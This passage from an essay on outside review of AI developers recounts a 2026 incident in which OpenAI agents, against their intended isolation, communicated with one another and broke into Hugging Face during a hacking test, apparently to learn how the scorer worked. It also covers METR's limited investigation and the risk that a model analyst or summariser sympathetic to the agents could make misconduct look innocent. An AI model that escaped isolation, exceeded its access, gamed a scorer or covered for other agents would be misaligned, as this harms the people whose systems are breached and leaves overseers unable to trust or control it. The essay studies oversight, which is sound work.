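A private review of alignment research could go wrong in the same way. Reviewers might correctly report that a secret proof contained no errors, while nobody examined whether the theorem applied to real AI systems. Donors could easily mistake that verdict for approval of the whole programme. Blaze had less privileged access than the panel, but he had a working device and could choose what to attack. When research consists mainly of arguments, outsiders have nothing comparable to experiment on, so the reviewers' access and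 the scope of their questions matter more.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also worked with Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on an outside assessment of the agents' behavior.

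METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their private reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

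The investigation added a lot to what the public knew. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first account, as summarised in July by The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

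OpenAI invited the investigators and set the dates they could examine. According to METR, these ran from 26 June to 13 July, although almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation covered seven questions and excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own account covered events before and after the attack, so readers had to rely on the company for those periods.

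Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators considerable access. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back when they reported gaps in the data, and increased the number of records from about 285 to about 1,300. Without the additional visits, the investigators would have published at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name.

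The investigators could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent or so. METR warned that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule out deliberate deception. The arrangement is rather like having NSA staff help run the panel's tests, with the added problem that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in under investigation.

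OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. It also marked the places where it and OpenAI had agreed on how to describe a deletion, and stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge whether the deletions changed the conclusions, but they have to trust METR to make it honestly.

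METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A more important pressure was its wish to investigate again. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This admission is admirably frank, and it shows that a company can influence what a reviewer writes without making threats.

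Readers disagreed about how much the report was worth. In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, one complained that the team was far too small and that the questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen. Another said no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted companies to give outsiders the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. A third thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account, which seems right. The report corrected an important detail and described its own weaknesses well, and readers could not have got either from a bare statement that outside experts were satisfied.

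In July, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review those investigations, and to trace the agents' motives back to their training. METR's August investigation fell short of this because OpenAI removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used.

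Outsiders can also examine the risk reports that companies publish. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion cited Anthropic's August risk report, which described how AI models summarise agents' work in layers before an employee sees it. The reader worried that a sympathetic model might make bad behaviour look innocent, as METR had observed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone could raise this objection because the method was public. To find out whether this happens at Anthropic, someone would need the kind of access METR had at OpenAI, so that they could compare the summaries with the original records.

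### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator does not have to wait for an invitation when something goes wrong, and can notice problems the company would not have thought to ask about. This could remedy one of the main weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation, which was that OpenAI decided which weeks mattered.

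But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, which would make them less useful for finding errors. The pledges are also voluntary. Unless the companies give up the power to choose the evaluators, restrict their access or edit what they publish, an embedded evaluator will have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty can make it harder for a company to avoid another audit after an unwelcome report. The auditor may still not be independent, because a company that selects and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. An audit of safety procedures also doesn't establish that the research behind them is correct. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests measured the wrong thing.

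Donors to a small nonprofit can't rely on laws written for large AI companies, but they can ask for review on better terms than OpenAI's. They could choose the reviewer, pay them from a separate fund, and have the organisation announce the review and its questions before it begins. The organisation could still remove dangerous details, but it couldn't quietly drop a bad verdict, because donors would know to expect the results.
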